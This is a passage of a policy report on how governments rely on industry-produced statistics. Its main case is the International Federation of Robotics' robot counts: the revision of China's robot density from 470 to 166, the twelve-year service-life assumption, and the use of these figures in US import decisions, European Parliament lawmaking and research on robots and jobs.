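# Industry statistics as evidence in AI policy: cases from robotics, medicines and frontier AI

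## Why governments use figures that industry produces

Industry statistics are figures that companies, trade associations, or bodies they largely fund produce about their own products or markets. Official statistics come from a public agency that collects them using published methods. Governments rely on industry statistics when they write robot strategies, stockpile medicines, judge how fast artificial intelligence (AI) is spreading through the economy, and weigh the risks of new AI models.

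In November 2024 the International Federation of Robotics (IFR), the robot industry's world trade body, ranked China third in the world for robot density, with 470 industrial robots in use per 10,000 manufacturing workers (*Global Robot Density in Factories Doubled in Seven Years*). A later IFR release, *Robot Density Surges in Europe, Asia and Americas*, put the figure at 166 and ranked China 22nd. China had more robots by then, but its density fell because the IFR used updated Chinese labour data, which roughly tripled its earlier count of about 37 million manufacturing workers.

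### Who produces the figures

The producers differ in what data they can get and in what they stand to gain. A trade association adds up figures reported by firms in its trade. IFR's office is based at VDMA, the German engineering association, according to the letterhead of IFR's *China Tops World Record of 2 Million Factory Robots* (2025). IFR's members want good market data for planning, and they also want governments to think that robots matter. University centres funded by companies do the same kind of work under an academic name, and one of them produced a much-quoted estimate of the cost of developing a drug.

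The sponsor of a product, such as a flu medicine, runs the trials itself and keeps the patient files. Consultancies and investors survey businesses they hope to advise, or measure a market in which they own shares. AI developers combine several of these roles. A developer builds the model, chooses the tests, runs them and publishes the scores, and it alone has full access to the system.

### Why governments depend on them

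The most obvious reason is that firms hold the data. In *The Greatest Number*, an interview with Triple Canopy, the historian of science Theodore Porter points out that until recently only states could collect social data on a large scale. Private businesses now do so too, and they record purchases and clicks as they happen, unlike a census, which is a planned count. Nobody outside an AI company can see what its customers ask its chatbot. The companies also do a large share of the research on the safety of their own systems. In *Smokescreen*, which addresses the dispute over how much evidence AI policy should wait for, Hiscott (2025) argues that they have grown more secretive about the results.

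Official counting is also slow and expensive. An agency has to know in advance what to ask, write a questionnaire, draw a sample and get busy firms to answer. Siddhi Pal, who leads research on the AI workforce at the think tank interface, wrote in the Diplomatic Courier in April 2026 that national employment surveys were not designed to track where AI specialists train or move, and that by the time agencies revise the questions the labour market has changed again. Her team built its own dataset for Europe because it found no comparable public data. Pal also argues that think tanks should fill such gaps, and she has an interest in that view, but the gap she describes is real. The 2021 proposal *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* warned that if governments did not build their own capacity to measure AI, the private sector would increasingly know things they did not, and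 new systems would surprise lawmakers, who would then legislate in a hurry.

Officials can get industry's headline figures for free, in a form they can paste into a briefing. A press release from the International Federation of Robotics (IFR) includes a ranking, a record figure and a quotation from the federation's president. The full reports cost money, so most people who repeat the headline number have never seen how the federation calculated it.

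### What the theories explain

Political scientists long described lobbying as a trade of campaign money for votes, or as persuasion. Neither account fits well with the observation that lobbyists spend most of their time on legislators who already agree with them. In *Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy*, Hall and Deardorff (2006) assume that a legislator has limited personal time, staff time and expertise to divide between progress on one issue and progress on everything else. In their model, the lobbyist moves the legislator's budget line, which shows the combinations of progress these resources allow, without changing the legislator's preferences.

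A ready-made speech works like a simple grant. It shifts the legislator's budget line outward in parallel, and the legislator spends part of the time saved on other business. Hall and Deardorff argue that the help more often resembles a matching grant, because the legislator's office has to do some work of its own to use it. The budget line then pivots. Progress on issue A takes less effort relative to progress on other issues, so the legislator works more on A, sometimes at the expense of the others. Lobbyists should therefore help their strongest allies most, leave opponents alone and seldom bother with the undecided. Serlin and You (2026), writing on American trade policy, also judge that the quid pro quo view is at odds with much of the evidence on how lobbying works.

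A statistic is a small subsidy of this kind. Manufacturing Dive reported that Jeff Burnstein, president of the Association for Advancing Automation, told a House subcommittee that China was installing nearly ten times as many robots a year as the United States. He and other witnesses proposed a national robotics strategy, with a central government office and federal agencies as leading buyers of American robots. The number may well be right, but a legislator who already favours such a strategy has little reason to test it and, on Hall and Deardorff's theory, is also the most likely to receive it.

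Wagner (2010), in *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture*, describes a different mechanism, which she drew from the pollution rules of the US Environmental Protection Agency. American agencies must consider every comment they receive on a proposed rule, and the law does not require anyone to condense what they send. Well-funded participants therefore have a strong incentive to send more, agency staff cannot keep up, and poorer groups drop out because they lack the time and expertise. Wagner calls the result information capture, which can happen without bad intent and even while officials try to resist it. Her account fits a single density figure badly, because one number does not overwhelm officials. It may fit better where the evidence is long and technical, as with system cards, the documents in which AI developers report their own tests of a new model.

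Evidence from AI policy is mixed. In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) used a language model to extract the citations from 2,664 public comments on 40 US federal dockets about AI. After adjusting for length, comments from universities, civil society groups, government bodies and trade associations contained 1.7 to 2.4 times as many citations as those from businesses. About half of the business comments cited the company's own material, but the researchers were surprised to find that this rate was not reliably different from the rate at which other groups cited their own. Trade associations cited legal sources at more than three times the rate of businesses. Tran and colleagues suggest a division of labour in which firms make the claims and their trade associations supply the documents.

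This is evidence against the simple claim that companies overwhelm regulators with documents. It is weaker evidence about self-citation, because the method recognises an organisation's own research articles more easily than its own web pages, and businesses mostly cite web pages. Companies can also influence regulators in other ways, including lobbying, testimony and the press.

A broader literature on regulatory capture, in which an industry comes to dominate the bodies that oversee it, covers those channels. The economist George Stigler claimed that industries tend to acquire their own regulation and shape it for their benefit, and *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) applies this claim to AI. According to the paper, the risk of capture is greater where innovation is fast, resources are concentrated and the industry knows much more than the regulator. *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane,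 Angius and colleagues, 2026) lists 27 mechanisms of influence and reports 249 instances of them in 100 news articles. Two of the mechanisms bear directly on statistics. One is "speculative studies", which lack scientific rigour, and the other is governments repeating the industry's framing while playing down other views.

Birhane and colleagues' list is useful for knowing what to look for, but it is weak evidence of how common the mechanisms are. The researchers picked 25 of the articles from their own collection and drew the other 75 from Reuters coverage around three international AI summits. Two annotators labelled each article, and before they discussed their differences they had chosen identical mechanisms for only 21 articles and had none in common for 35. The researchers call the study descriptive and do not try to estimate how much capture occurs.

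Porter's book *Trust in Numbers* (1995) examines why officials want numbers so badly. The accountants and public engineers he studied often preferred to use their judgement, but they adopted rigid numerical rules when sceptical outsiders attacked them, because a calculation looks the same whoever performs it. An unelected official facing critics is in much the same position. Jerome Ravetz's 1997 review of the book, *In Numbers We Trust* in Issues in Science and Technology, stresses that such trust may rest less on the solidity of the numbers than on the needs of the experts and clients who use them. If so, a ministry may keep using a figure it knows to be rough because it needs something to cite.

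### How a figure travels

Robot density took a fairly typical route into policy. Robot suppliers report their sales to the International Federation of Robotics (IFR), which uses these reports to estimate the number of robots in use. The federation then publicises its rankings in press releases such as *China Overtakes Germany and Japan in Robot Density*, which went out over a commercial news wire. Think tanks cite the figures in turn. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), in Washington, had reprinted an earlier ranking, with the source named, in *China Surpassed the United States in Industrial Robot Density in 2021* (2023). Its later report *A Time to Act* (2025) used the federation's figure of 285 robots per 10,000 American manufacturing workers to argue that the United States had fallen behind.

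The material then reaches lawmakers. Michael Robbins's (2026) written testimony for a House hearing on robotics lists the ITIF report in its footnotes. A congressional aide who looked up that footnote would find a think tank's report, and would have to follow a second footnote to find the trade body.

The figure of 470 also appeared in a report by the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, and Indian news sites picked it up from that report in November 2025. Babushahi repeated the commission's account of a rise from 19 robots per 10,000 workers in 2015. New Kerala's *US Study Warns* listed the same rise among its key points without a source, under a headline that credits an American study. The figure now had a government's authority, although no government had counted the robots.

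Corrections can also spread. The trade magazine The Robot Report covered the revision, and the Center for Strategic and International Studies, another Washington think tank, gives the revised figure of 166 on its page *Is China Leading the Robotics Revolution?*. But a report already in print still has the old number.

### What can be said for an interested source

A source with a stake in policy can still be accurate. Trade bodies deal with the same officials for years, and Hall and Deardorff note that lying can ruin a lobbyist in Congress. Firms buy industry data to plan their own production, so a federation that padded its counts would be misleading its customers. In *China's Robot Density is Overstated*, ameliakmichael challenged the density figure for China but saw no reason to doubt the count of robots. The error was in the number of workers, which the federation seems to have taken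 from an official Chinese yearbook.

Figures that governments produce are not necessarily neutral either. Ravetz recalls that in the 1930s two US federal agencies with rival plans for the same rivers, the Army Corps of Engineers and the Bureau of Reclamation, each produced cost-benefit analyses that matched its own mandate. On many subjects, a government that refused industry figures would have no figures at all, which is hardly a better basis for a decision.

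The argument from reputation is a good one against invented numbers. It does much less against a convenient definition, which nobody would call a lie and which a producer can adopt in perfectly good faith. Knowing that a producer has an interest therefore settles little, and five further questions help more:

1. Who counts, and who pays for the counting?
2. What exactly do they count?
3. Who can see the raw data, meaning the company returns, patient files or model outputs behind the published figure?
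4. Who used the figure, and for what decision?
5. If the figure was wrong, how did the error come to light?

A figure can do well on some of these five questions and badly on others. For example, a trade body may count robots carefully but divide by the wrong workforce, and a drug company may run a sound trial but publish only a summary of it. The most revealing question is probably how an error came to light, because the answer shows whether anyone outside could notice it. If no error has ever surfaced, the figure may be sound, or it may be impossible to measure independently. Independent measurement is done by people who gain nothing from the result and who can see the raw data or run the test themselves.

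## The robot federation's counts and China's revised density figure

Outsiders could catch the error in China's robot density because the International Federation of Robotics (IFR) published both the density and the number of robots, so anyone could divide one by the other. But most of the work behind those numbers happens earlier, when an office in Frankfurt collects sales returns from robot makers, and nobody outside that office sees the returns.

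### Who does the counting

In *World Robotics 2025*, the federation's yearbook on industrial robots, Müller (2025) explains how the Statistical Department he directs compiles the figures. The department is based at VDMA's robotics branch, according to VDMA's *World Robotics* sales page. VDMA's service company owns the copyright in the yearbook, and the Japanese robot maker FANUC sponsored the cover and editorial of the 2025 edition. On the order form for IFR's *World Robotics 2026*, the version with database access costs 2,500 euros. IFR (2026) promised free statistics to every company, including robot makers, that fills in one of its surveys.

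Müller says the primary goal of the statistics is to provide information "on the robotics industry to the robotics industry", and gives this as the reason IFR sometimes departs from the international standard's definition of a robot. In *Global robot statistics*, a page for a wider public, IFR notes that governments, the United Nations and the OECD use its data as a basis for policy.

The two statements are compatible, but they help to explain which figures get the most care. A company planning its sales wants to know how many robots each market bought last year, and Müller calls new installations the main indicator. The mistake was in robot density, which matters much more to a ministry comparing its country with its rivals than to a firm selling welding arms.

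### From a sale to a statistic

IFR's constitution requires member suppliers and national robot associations to submit data, and the department invites all other suppliers to take part. Companies report their robots by country, by the customer's industry and by application, such as welding or stacking pallets. The national associations submit data from their own markets, which the department uses to check the companies' figures and to fill gaps left by companies that did not report.

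The associations differ in what they can supply. The Japan Robot Association reports the worldwide shipments of Japanese firms. The Association for Advancing Automation (A3), which represents the North American industry, has provided separate figures for the United States only since 2011; before that, IFR had one figure for the United States, Canada and Mexico together. Legal restrictions allow the Chinese Robot Industry Alliance to report only its own members' sales. Chinese makers outside the alliance can report to IFR directly, but any that don't would make China's count too low. That could matter a good deal, since Chinese makers sold 195,000 of the 354,000 robots installed in China in 2025, according to IFR's *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*.

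Robot suppliers partly decide what counts as an industrial robot. The basic definition is a reprogrammable arm or similar manipulator that moves along at least three axes and does industrial work. IFR's Robot Supplier Committee chose to include every machine with a typical industrial build, whatever its job, so the industrial statistics include robot arms that mix drinks in bars. They exclude arms controlled by the machine tool they serve. A wheeled robot that carries goods around a factory is a service robot, but if it has an arm on top, IFR counts the arm separately as an industrial robot.

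IFR would like to count each robot when a customer installs it, but it accepts shipment data because many suppliers know only when they shipped the robot. This can put a robot in the wrong country if a reseller exports it without telling the maker. It can also put a robot in the wrong year if, at year's end, the robot is still in a warehouse or with the engineers who build it into a production line.

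Competition law limits what IFR can publish. The department withholds any figure that fewer than four companies contributed to, so that nobody can work out a rival's sales. If only three firms sold robots for metal casting in some country, IFR would move those robots into a broader class, "handling unspecified", and print a zero for metal casting. A zero in the tables can therefore mean that a few firms sold a fair number of robots, which can mislead economists who study robots industry by industry.

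Only the department's staff can see the company returns, and Müller promises that they will never share them, even with others inside IFR. This confidentiality makes sense because suppliers would probably stop reporting if competitors could read their sales, but it also prevents statistical agencies and researchers from recalculating the totals.

In September 2026 IFR forecast 655,000 robot installations for that year and 806,000 for 2029. The yearbook's forecasts draw on economic conditions, technical progress and the opinions of leading robot makers, large users and national associations. Robot makers therefore help forecast their own sales, and these forecasts are less reliable than counts of past sales.

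### The twelve-year assumption

To count the robots a country has in use, IFR also needs to know when old robots leave service, which it has no practical way of observing. Japan's association calculates Japan's stock itself. For every other country, IFR adds up the last twelve years of installations, assuming that each robot works for exactly twelve years. The stock at the end of 2024 is therefore the sum of installations from 2013 to 2024.

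The evidence for a twelve-year service life is thin and old. In 2000 the UN Economic Commission for Europe and IFR ran a pilot study with major robot makers, which suggested that twelve years was a cautious estimate and the real average might be closer to fifteen. Tax rules assume a shorter life. German tables write off a robot in a car factory over five years, and American law also uses five, though Müller thinks these periods are too short because owners can refurbish their machines. He also expects the cheap robots that have appeared in recent years to last less than five years. IFR will nevertheless keep using twelve years in its calculation "until further notice".

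The effect of IFR's twelve-year rule depends on how fast a country's installations have grown. If robots last fifteen years and a country installs the same number every year, its true stock is 25 per cent above IFR's estimate. If installations have grown by 20 per cent a year, the gap is only about 5 per cent. The rule therefore probably understates the stock in countries that automated early and now buy at a steady pace, such as Germany, by more than it understates China's. It overstates the stock in countries that buy many cheap, short-lived robots, because IFR keeps counting the machines after their owners have scrapped them.

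Müller sets out the assumption and the evidence against it in the chapter that IFR publishes for free. But press releases give the stock as a plain count, such as the "record 5 million units" of 2025, and readers of the headline can't tell that it is a sum of past sales.

### How 470 became 166

Anyone who knows a country's stock of robots and its density can run the density sum backwards:

workers = robots ÷ density × 10,000

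ameliakmichael, a blogger without access to the paid report, did this for several countries. For the United States in 2023 the answer was 12.9 million workers, which matches the official payroll survey. For Japan in 2024 it was 10.1 million, against an OECD estimate of about 10.5 million. China had about 1.76 million robots in 2023 and a density of 470, which gave some 37 million workers. IFR's own president had mentioned that number in public. China's census for 2023 had found 105 million manufacturing employees, with another 18 million people self-employed.

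Michael thinks the 37 million came from a line in the Chinese Statistical Yearbook for "urban non-private units", a category left over from the planned economy. It excludes private companies and rural ones. The yearbook's figure for 2023 was 35.8 million. A lag may explain the difference, since Müller notes that employment data arrive late and that IFR often has to use preliminary or estimated figures. With this kind of denominator, density rises when a worker moves from a state factory to a private one, even if no robots are added.

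The table shows how China's 2023 robot density changes when the stock stays at 1.76 million robots and only the workforce figure varies. The IFR put US density at 295 that year.

| Who counts as a manufacturing worker in China | Workers | Robots per 10,000 workers |
|---|---|---|
| IFR's old basis, apparently urban non-private units | 37 million | 470 |
| Employees of all companies and other legal entities | 105 million | about 167 |
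| The same, plus the self-employed | 123 million | about 143 |

On the old basis China was well ahead of the United States. On either of the others it had roughly half the American density.

In April 2026 the IFR published its revised 2024 figure of 166 for China, alongside 307 for the United States. The release reported that China's density had grown by 17 per cent over the year but did not mention the earlier figure of 470, so readers who remembered that figure would have been baffled.

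Michael added a note to her post pointing out that the new figure was close to her estimate of 167. The agreement is partly a coincidence, because her estimate was for 2023 and IFR's was for 2024, a year in which China installed another 295,000 robots. If IFR's 2024 figure of 166 reflects growth of 17 per cent, its revised figure for 2023 must be about 142, roughly 15 per cent below hers.

The gap comes from the workforce count. IFR put China's stock at about 2 million robots in 2024. Adding that year's installations to the 1.76 million and subtracting the few machines that reached the age limit gives roughly 2.03 million. Dividing this by 166 robots per 10,000 workers gives about 122 million workers, almost exactly the census total including the self-employed, whom Michael had left out. On her definition, China's density for 2024 would have been about 190.

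So China's new figure may be slightly too low for a comparison with the United States. The American payroll survey leaves out the self-employed, and the 12.9 million figure matches that survey. IFR's release uses both "employees" and "persons employed", which are different groups in China, where 18 million people in manufacturing are self-employed. In the same release, Takayuki Ito, the federation's president at the time, praised density as "a uniform basis for comparison". That is true only if every country's workforce count includes the same kinds of people, and the calculation suggests that the counts still differ. China ranks below the United States either way, since 190 is also far below 307.

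Müller's chapter warns that density figures in particular may need revising because employment data come late, but its section on major revisions reports none since the previous edition. IFR's April release attributed China's revised density of 166 to the edition that contains this chapter. A revision that cut the density of the world's largest robot market by about two thirds should have been listed in that section.

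There is no evidence that Michael's post prompted the revision, and IFR may have just picked up the new census. Still, for as long as the old method was in use, anyone with the Chinese figures could have found the error by simple division. Many well-staffed institutions repeated the result without doing that calculation.

### What users of the old figure said afterwards

Michael's post links to eight examples of people citing the old density. Think tanks, witnesses before Congress and a congressional commission had cited the federation's densities in the American debate about China, often alongside calls for a national robotics strategy, which continued after the figure was revised.

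Demaitre (2026), in *IFR reports robot density increase across Europe, Asia, and the Americas*, collected reactions for The Robot Report on the day the new figures came out. Jeff Burnstein, the president of A3, accepted that China trailed other major countries in density but expected it to "advance quickly" at its current pace. His colleague Alex Shikany pointed to the gap between the United States and "the world's most automated economies" and repeated that the country needed a national robotics strategy. South Korea has the highest density, at 1,220. A3 had based its case on China's installations, which the revision did not change, and on American density, which was still below that of several allies. Still, A3 made the same recommendation after China's density figure fell by two thirds, so that figure probably had little influence on it.

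Aaron Prather, who runs robotics programmes at the standards body ASTM International, called the change "a correction" and welcomed what looked like better data. He wrote that people would have to rethink how they see China as a robot power.

IFR's own numbers provide a rough test of Burnstein's forecast. China's density grew by 17 per cent in 2024 and America's by about 4 per cent. If both rates continued, China would overtake the United States in about 2030. But the two countries installed robots at similar rates relative to their workforces. Based on 122 million workers in China and 12.9 million in the United States, China installed about 24 robots per 10,000 workers in 2024 and the United States about 27. In 2025 the rates were about 29 and 30.

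China's density grows faster mainly because its robots are young. American factories installed 27 robots per 10,000 workers that year, but the country's density rose by only 12, largely because a batch of robots from twelve years earlier dropped out of the count. China had bought few robots twelve years earlier, so almost none dropped out of its count. If both countries kept buying at the 2025 rate, both densities would settle at around 350 after twelve years. China would catch up, but more slowly than the growth rates suggest, and it would pull ahead only if its factories bought more robots per worker than American ones.

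One claim about Chinese policy looks different as well. In October 2025 the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a Washington think tank, told the US Commerce Department that China had met its goal of 150 robots per 10,000 employees by 2020. Strictly, FDD's *Section 232 National Security Investigation of Imports of Robotics and Industrial Machinery* (2025) describes the goal as something China "has now accomplished", without giving the year. The claim survives the revision, but only just. On the old series China had passed 150 with hundreds to spare. On the revised one it stood at about 142 in 2023 and crossed the line in 2024, four years after the deadline. (The think tank describes the goal as covering the whole economy. If that were right, China would be nowhere near it.)

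### Robot figures in the 2026 import decisions

FDD was responding to a request for evidence from the Commerce Department, which had opened an investigation on 2 September 2025 into whether imports of robots and industrial machinery threatened national security. The investigation fell under Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962, which lets the president restrict imports on security grounds. According to the law firm ArentFox Schiff, the department asked the public about US demand for robots, how much of it domestic makers could meet, and the role of foreign suppliers.

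A government with good statistics of its own would hardly need to ask these questions. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) replied that estimating demand was nearly impossible, because companies buy robots from each other privately and see no reason to publish their purchases. It complained that the few available providers, including IFR and investment bank analysts, play "a disproportionate role in shaping discourse". CSET still used IFR's figures, for lack of anything better, and took its robot density figure for South Korea from a post on the PatentPC blog.

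FDD also wrote in its comment that China installed 300,000 robots in 2024, a count it credited to the New York Times and described as nearly ten times the American number. The count is close to IFR's 295,000. The ratio was about 8.6 for 2024 and 9.2 for 2025 by IFR's figures, so "nearly ten" is a generous rounding, though FDD's argument hardly depends on it.

For a decision about imports, however, the dollar figures in FDD's comment are more useful. The United States imported $707 million of industrial robots in 2024, mostly from Japan, Germany and South Korea. About 4 per cent, or $29.7 million, came from China. FDD took these values from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation and argued that China's share would probably grow. The number of robots in Chinese factories cannot show whether it will, because nearly all the robots China installs stay in China.

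US officials were worried about China. In June 2026 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told executives at a closed meeting that his department was studying Chinese robots made with state subsidies, according to a Politico report carried by AsiaOne (*US Commerce Secretary signals possible action on Chinese robots after review*, 2026).

President Trump acted on the investigation on 28 October 2026 by issuing the proclamation *Adjusting Imports of Robotics, Industrial Machinery, and Their Parts and Components* (White House, 2026). It sets no tariffs for now and names no country, as Stan reported in *Robot imports ‘threaten to impair the national security’, Trump says* (2026). It orders the commerce secretary and the US Trade Representative to negotiate with trading partners and report within 180 days, by late April 2027. If the talks fail, the president may impose tariffs, quotas or fees.

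The proclamation's reasons are that American factories need these machines to make aircraft, ships and munitions, that American companies do not make enough of them, and that some foreign components carry cybersecurity risks. EconoTimes' *Trump Directs Trade Talks on Robotics Imports, Leaves Tariffs Open* (2026) cites two of the proclamation's figures, about $7.1 trillion of manufactured goods shipped in 2024 and about $86 billion of robotics and industrial equipment produced that year. Neither figure is a robot count or a density, and the US Census Bureau runs its own survey of manufacturers' shipments.

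In Stan and EconoTimes, the reporters mention IFR's figure of almost 38,500 industrial robots installed in the United States in 2025 as background. IFR's data certainly reached the Commerce Department through the public comments, but neither article connects the decision to them. On this evidence, the proclamation is a poor example of a government acting on an industry's numbers. It looks more like a decision about supply and security that could have gone the same way whatever China's robot density was.

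Three months earlier, the United States had also restricted foreign robots of kinds that IFR's industrial statistics do not cover. According to IFR, the Federal Communications Commission announced on 28 July 2026 that it had added foreign-produced "advanced robotic devices" to its Covered List of equipment that it may not authorise. The law firm Sidley (2026) explains that this bars new models of foreign humanoids, four-legged robots and other mobile ground robots from import and sale. The commission was acting on a security finding by an interagency body convened by the White House.

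The IFR classes wheeled mobile robots as service robots and surveys the makers of humanoids separately. Legislators can therefore learn very little about the machines on the commission's list from China's lead in factory robots, although the two are easily confused in a speech about Chinese robots.

### How far the counts can be trusted

The revision changed the denominator of the density ratio but not the count of robots, which Michael had never doubted. She warned against concluding that China lags in robotics, because its manufacturing sector is so large that it still installs far more robots than any other country. The newest figures support her. In September 2026 IFR reported that China had installed 354,000 robots in 2025, up 20 per cent and equal to 59 per cent of the world total. The United States passed Japan to take second place, with 38,500.

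Müller argues that the counts are reliable because they cover almost every robot maker in the world and his staff can compare the companies' returns with those of the national associations. Companies also have some incentive to report accurately. They use the totals to work out their own market share, so a company that inflated its return would distort a figure it relies on without impressing its competitors, who could not see the false number. A national association that wanted its country to look like a leader, or like a laggard in need of subsidy, might have a stronger motive to misreport, but its figures have to be consistent with what the companies report.

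Sales counts are also much better evidence than company announcements, the main alternative. CSET recalls that in 2011 Foxconn, the electronics manufacturer, announced a plan to put a million robots in its factories by 2014. By 2016 it had installed 40,000. A government that relied on the announcement would have overestimated Foxconn's robots by a factor of 25.

This defence is persuasive for annual installations, weaker for the stock, which depends on the twelve-year rule, and weakest for density, for which IFR has to use another body's count of workers. Outsiders would struggle to detect an error of 10 or 20 per cent in the installation counts, because the company returns are confidential and the United States, for one, has no official census of robots to compare them with. Interact Analysis, a market research firm with its own shipment forecasts, told Demaitre that IFR's densities were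 closely related to those forecasts, which is mild support from a firm in the same trade.

An error of that size would not matter for most policy uses. Even if IFR had overcounted China's purchases by a fifth, China would still be installing several times as many robots as the United States. Figures that are close together need more care. Germany had a density of 449 in 2024 and Japan 446, but Japan's association calculates its own stock, while IFR estimates Germany's with the twelve-year rule. A claim that one country has overtaken the other would therefore probably reflect a difference in method.

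## Robot sales figures in European lawmaking and in research on jobs

Footnotes in the American debate about robot density lead back to the International Federation of Robotics (IFR). In 2017 the European Parliament used the federation's sales figures to introduce a resolution on robots, without a footnote citing the federation. Labour economists turned the federation's counts of robots sold into estimates of jobs lost. When the press reports that "one robot replaces 3.3 workers", readers can easily miss that a trade body counted the robots.

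### A recital without a source

The European Parliament adopted its resolution *Civil Law Rules on Robotics* on 16 February 2017 by 451 votes to 138, with 20 abstentions, according to the summary in its legislative database. Recital D, one of the lettered reasons that precede the resolution's requests, states that robot sales grew by an average of 17 per cent a year between 2010 and 2014 and by 29 per cent in 2014, "the highest year-on-year increase ever", with car-parts suppliers and the electronics industry as the main drivers. The resolution gives no source for these figures, though it has footnotes for EU laws, the Schuman Declaration of 1950 and the Isaac Asimov story behind the three laws of robotics.

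Both figures come from IFR. *European Parliament approves resolution on robotics, job losses spark concerns*, a FinanceFeeds news report from the day of the vote, credits them to the federation, and IFR's 2015 yearbook gives the same percentages and names the same two industries. But IFR had said that more robots were sold in 2014 than in any earlier year, and Parliament's drafters wrongly wrote that the increase in sales was the largest ever. Sales grew faster in 2010, when they roughly doubled as factories began buying again after the financial crisis, and in 2011, when they rose by more than a third.

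Parliament also left out that IFR's figures are for industrial robots and for the whole world. A member could easily have read recital D as describing Europe, or the machines the resolution is mostly about: driverless cars, drones, care robots, surgical robots and "smart" robots that act on their own. Hardly any of these appear in IFR's industrial statistics.

Several people who read the sentence could have queried its sales figures. An October 2016 amendment, available on Parltrack, a site that republishes Parliament's records, reworded the half of the recital about patents but left the sales figures alone. The committee's final version of January 2017 kept them unchanged. In August, Mańko (2017), writing for Parliament's research service, repeated the figures of 17 and 29 per cent without a source beside them. By then a reader could reasonably have taken them for Parliament's own research.

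### What became of the robot tax

Parliament cannot propose EU legislation itself, so the resolution was a request to the European Commission. Members asked for a directive on who pays when a robot causes harm. They also wanted an EU register of advanced robots, closer monitoring of the jobs that robots create and destroy, and compulsory insurance backed by a compensation fund. They asked the Commission to consider a European agency for robotics and AI and, in the long run, a legal status of "electronic persons" for the most sophisticated machines. According to EU Reporter's *#Robots and #ArtificialIntelligence* (2017), their reasons were the economic potential of robots, safety, and the wish to set standards before other countries did.

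In its *Report with recommendations to the Commission on Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017), the European Parliament's legal affairs committee warned that robots might take over much human work without enough new jobs being created to replace those lost. It suggested examining a tax on the work a robot performs, or a fee for using one, to pay for retraining people who lost their jobs. It also wanted a debate about a general basic income.

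Neither idea is in the adopted text. Kirkpatrick (2017) repeated the Reuters headline *European parliament calls for robot law, rejects robot tax* on the robotics site Robohub. The plenary did delete the committee's proposal on the tax, but "rejects" is a little strong because the committee had only proposed looking into one.

Recital D, which contains the growth figures, is identical in both versions, although only one raised a robot tax. The figures therefore probably had little influence on that choice, especially since nobody can tell from sales growth whether robots destroy jobs. Economists were using IFR's data to study that question.

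### From national sales to local jobs

One of the two studies that set the pattern for this research, by Georg Graetz and Guy Michaels (2018), compared 14 industries in 17 countries between 1993 and 2007. For each industry in each country, they divided IFR's count of robots by the hours people worked, then tested whether productivity had risen faster where this ratio had risen most. *Tracking the Rise of Robots* (Jurkat, Klump and Schneider, 2021), a survey of IFR's dataset and the research built on it, reports their main result as robots adding about 0.36 percentage points to labour productivity growth, an effect comparable to that of the steam engine. Graetz and Michaels found no significant fall in total hours worked, though low-skilled workers' share of employment fell.

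Acemoglu and Restrepo (2020), in *Robots and Jobs*, looked at places. They divided the United States into 722 commuting zones, areas within which people live and work, and asked what happened to jobs and pay between 1990 and 2007 where robots were spreading fastest. But IFR does not count robots by town. The two economists had to infer a local figure from national ones, and in a column reposted as WITA's *Robots and jobs* they describe how:

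exposure of an area = sum over industries of (the industry's share of local jobs × the national rise in robots per 1,000 workers in that industry)

The table applies the formula to two invented towns, assuming that carmakers across the country add 20 robots per 1,000 workers, food processors add 2 and all other industries add none.

| | Car town | Market town |
|---|---|---|
| Share of jobs in car making | 10% | 1% |
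| Share of jobs in food processing | 5% | 5% |
| Exposure from car making | 0.10 × 20 = 2.0 | 0.01 × 20 = 0.2 |
| Exposure from food processing | 0.05 × 2 = 0.1 | 0.05 × 2 = 0.1 |
| Total, in robots per 1,000 workers | 2.1 | 0.3 |

The published version of the formula also adjusts for growth in each industry's output, so that an industry buying robots only because it is expanding does not appear to be automating.

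Acemoglu and Restrepo estimate that one more robot per thousand workers lowers the employment rate, the share of the population in work, by 0.2 percentage points and wages by 0.42 per cent. These figures are for the country as a whole and amount to about 3.3 jobs per robot. (The university's own account, reposted as Robohub's *How many jobs do robots really replace*, has "0.2 percent", which is a smaller drop than 0.2 percentage points.)

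The difference robots make between two areas is larger than their national effect, because robots in one area make goods cheaper for buyers in others. The first version of the paper, Acemoglu and Restrepo (2017), estimated that each extra robot per thousand workers lowered an area's employment rate by 0.37 percentage points and its wages by 0.73 per cent relative to other areas. At those rates, robots would have cut the car town's employment rate by about 0.7 points more than the market town's, and its wages by about 1.3 per cent more.

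The well-known estimate of jobs lost per robot fell by about 40 per cent in three years. In April 2017 *Robots and Jobs in the US Labor Market*, a summary from the NBER, the American research bureau that had issued the first version of the research, gave it as 5.6. Three years later it was 3.3. Both versions used IFR's robot counts, so the fall came from the economists' part of the calculation.

There are still good reasons to take the negative sign seriously. The areas that later became most exposed to robots had not been doing unusually badly before 1990. The result also holds when Acemoglu and Restrepo leave out the car industry, which uses the most robots, and when they account for Chinese imports and computers.

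### What an audit of the dataset found

Jurkat and colleagues checked the data used in both studies. Their most awkward finding for research on jobs is that, on average between 1993 and 2019, 45 per cent of a country's robots were not assigned to any industry. This average gives small countries the same weight as large ones, and the share for all the world's robots taken together was about 20 per cent. For the United States it averaged about 63 per cent, because IFR had no American breakdown by industry before 2004.

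Acemoglu and Restrepo had American robot data by industry for only the last four of the fifteen years from 1993 to 2007, so they used the growth of robots in European industries over the whole period to predict growth in the same American industries. The European data also help to separate the effect of robots from other causes of job losses. If an American carmaker in trouble buys robots and lays people off for the same reason, the robots will seem to have caused the layoffs. One American firm's troubles do not affect what European carmakers buy, so using European data avoids this problem.

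They also assigned the unlabelled robots to industries in proportion to the labelled ones. Suppose a country adds 1,000 robots and IFR knows the industry of 400, of which 300 went to carmakers. The rule assigns carmakers three quarters of the other 600 as well, for a total of 750, although suppliers reported only 300. If the unlabelled robots in fact went to plastics firms, the car town's exposure in the example above would be two and a half times its true value. Graetz and Michaels left unlabelled robots out, which avoids the guess but makes every industry's count too low.

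The labels have improved since then. The share of robots without an industry label fell from an average of 74 per cent in 1993–2004 to 34 per cent in 2005–2019. But in Germany, France and Italy, which used to label nearly all robots, the share has risen since about 2005, and in Italy it stood at 24 per cent in 2019.

Jurkat and colleagues also calculated how fast robots disappear from IFR's stock under its twelve-year rule. The rate is whatever makes the books balance:

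depreciation rate = 1 − (stock at year-end − robots installed that year) ÷ stock a year earlier

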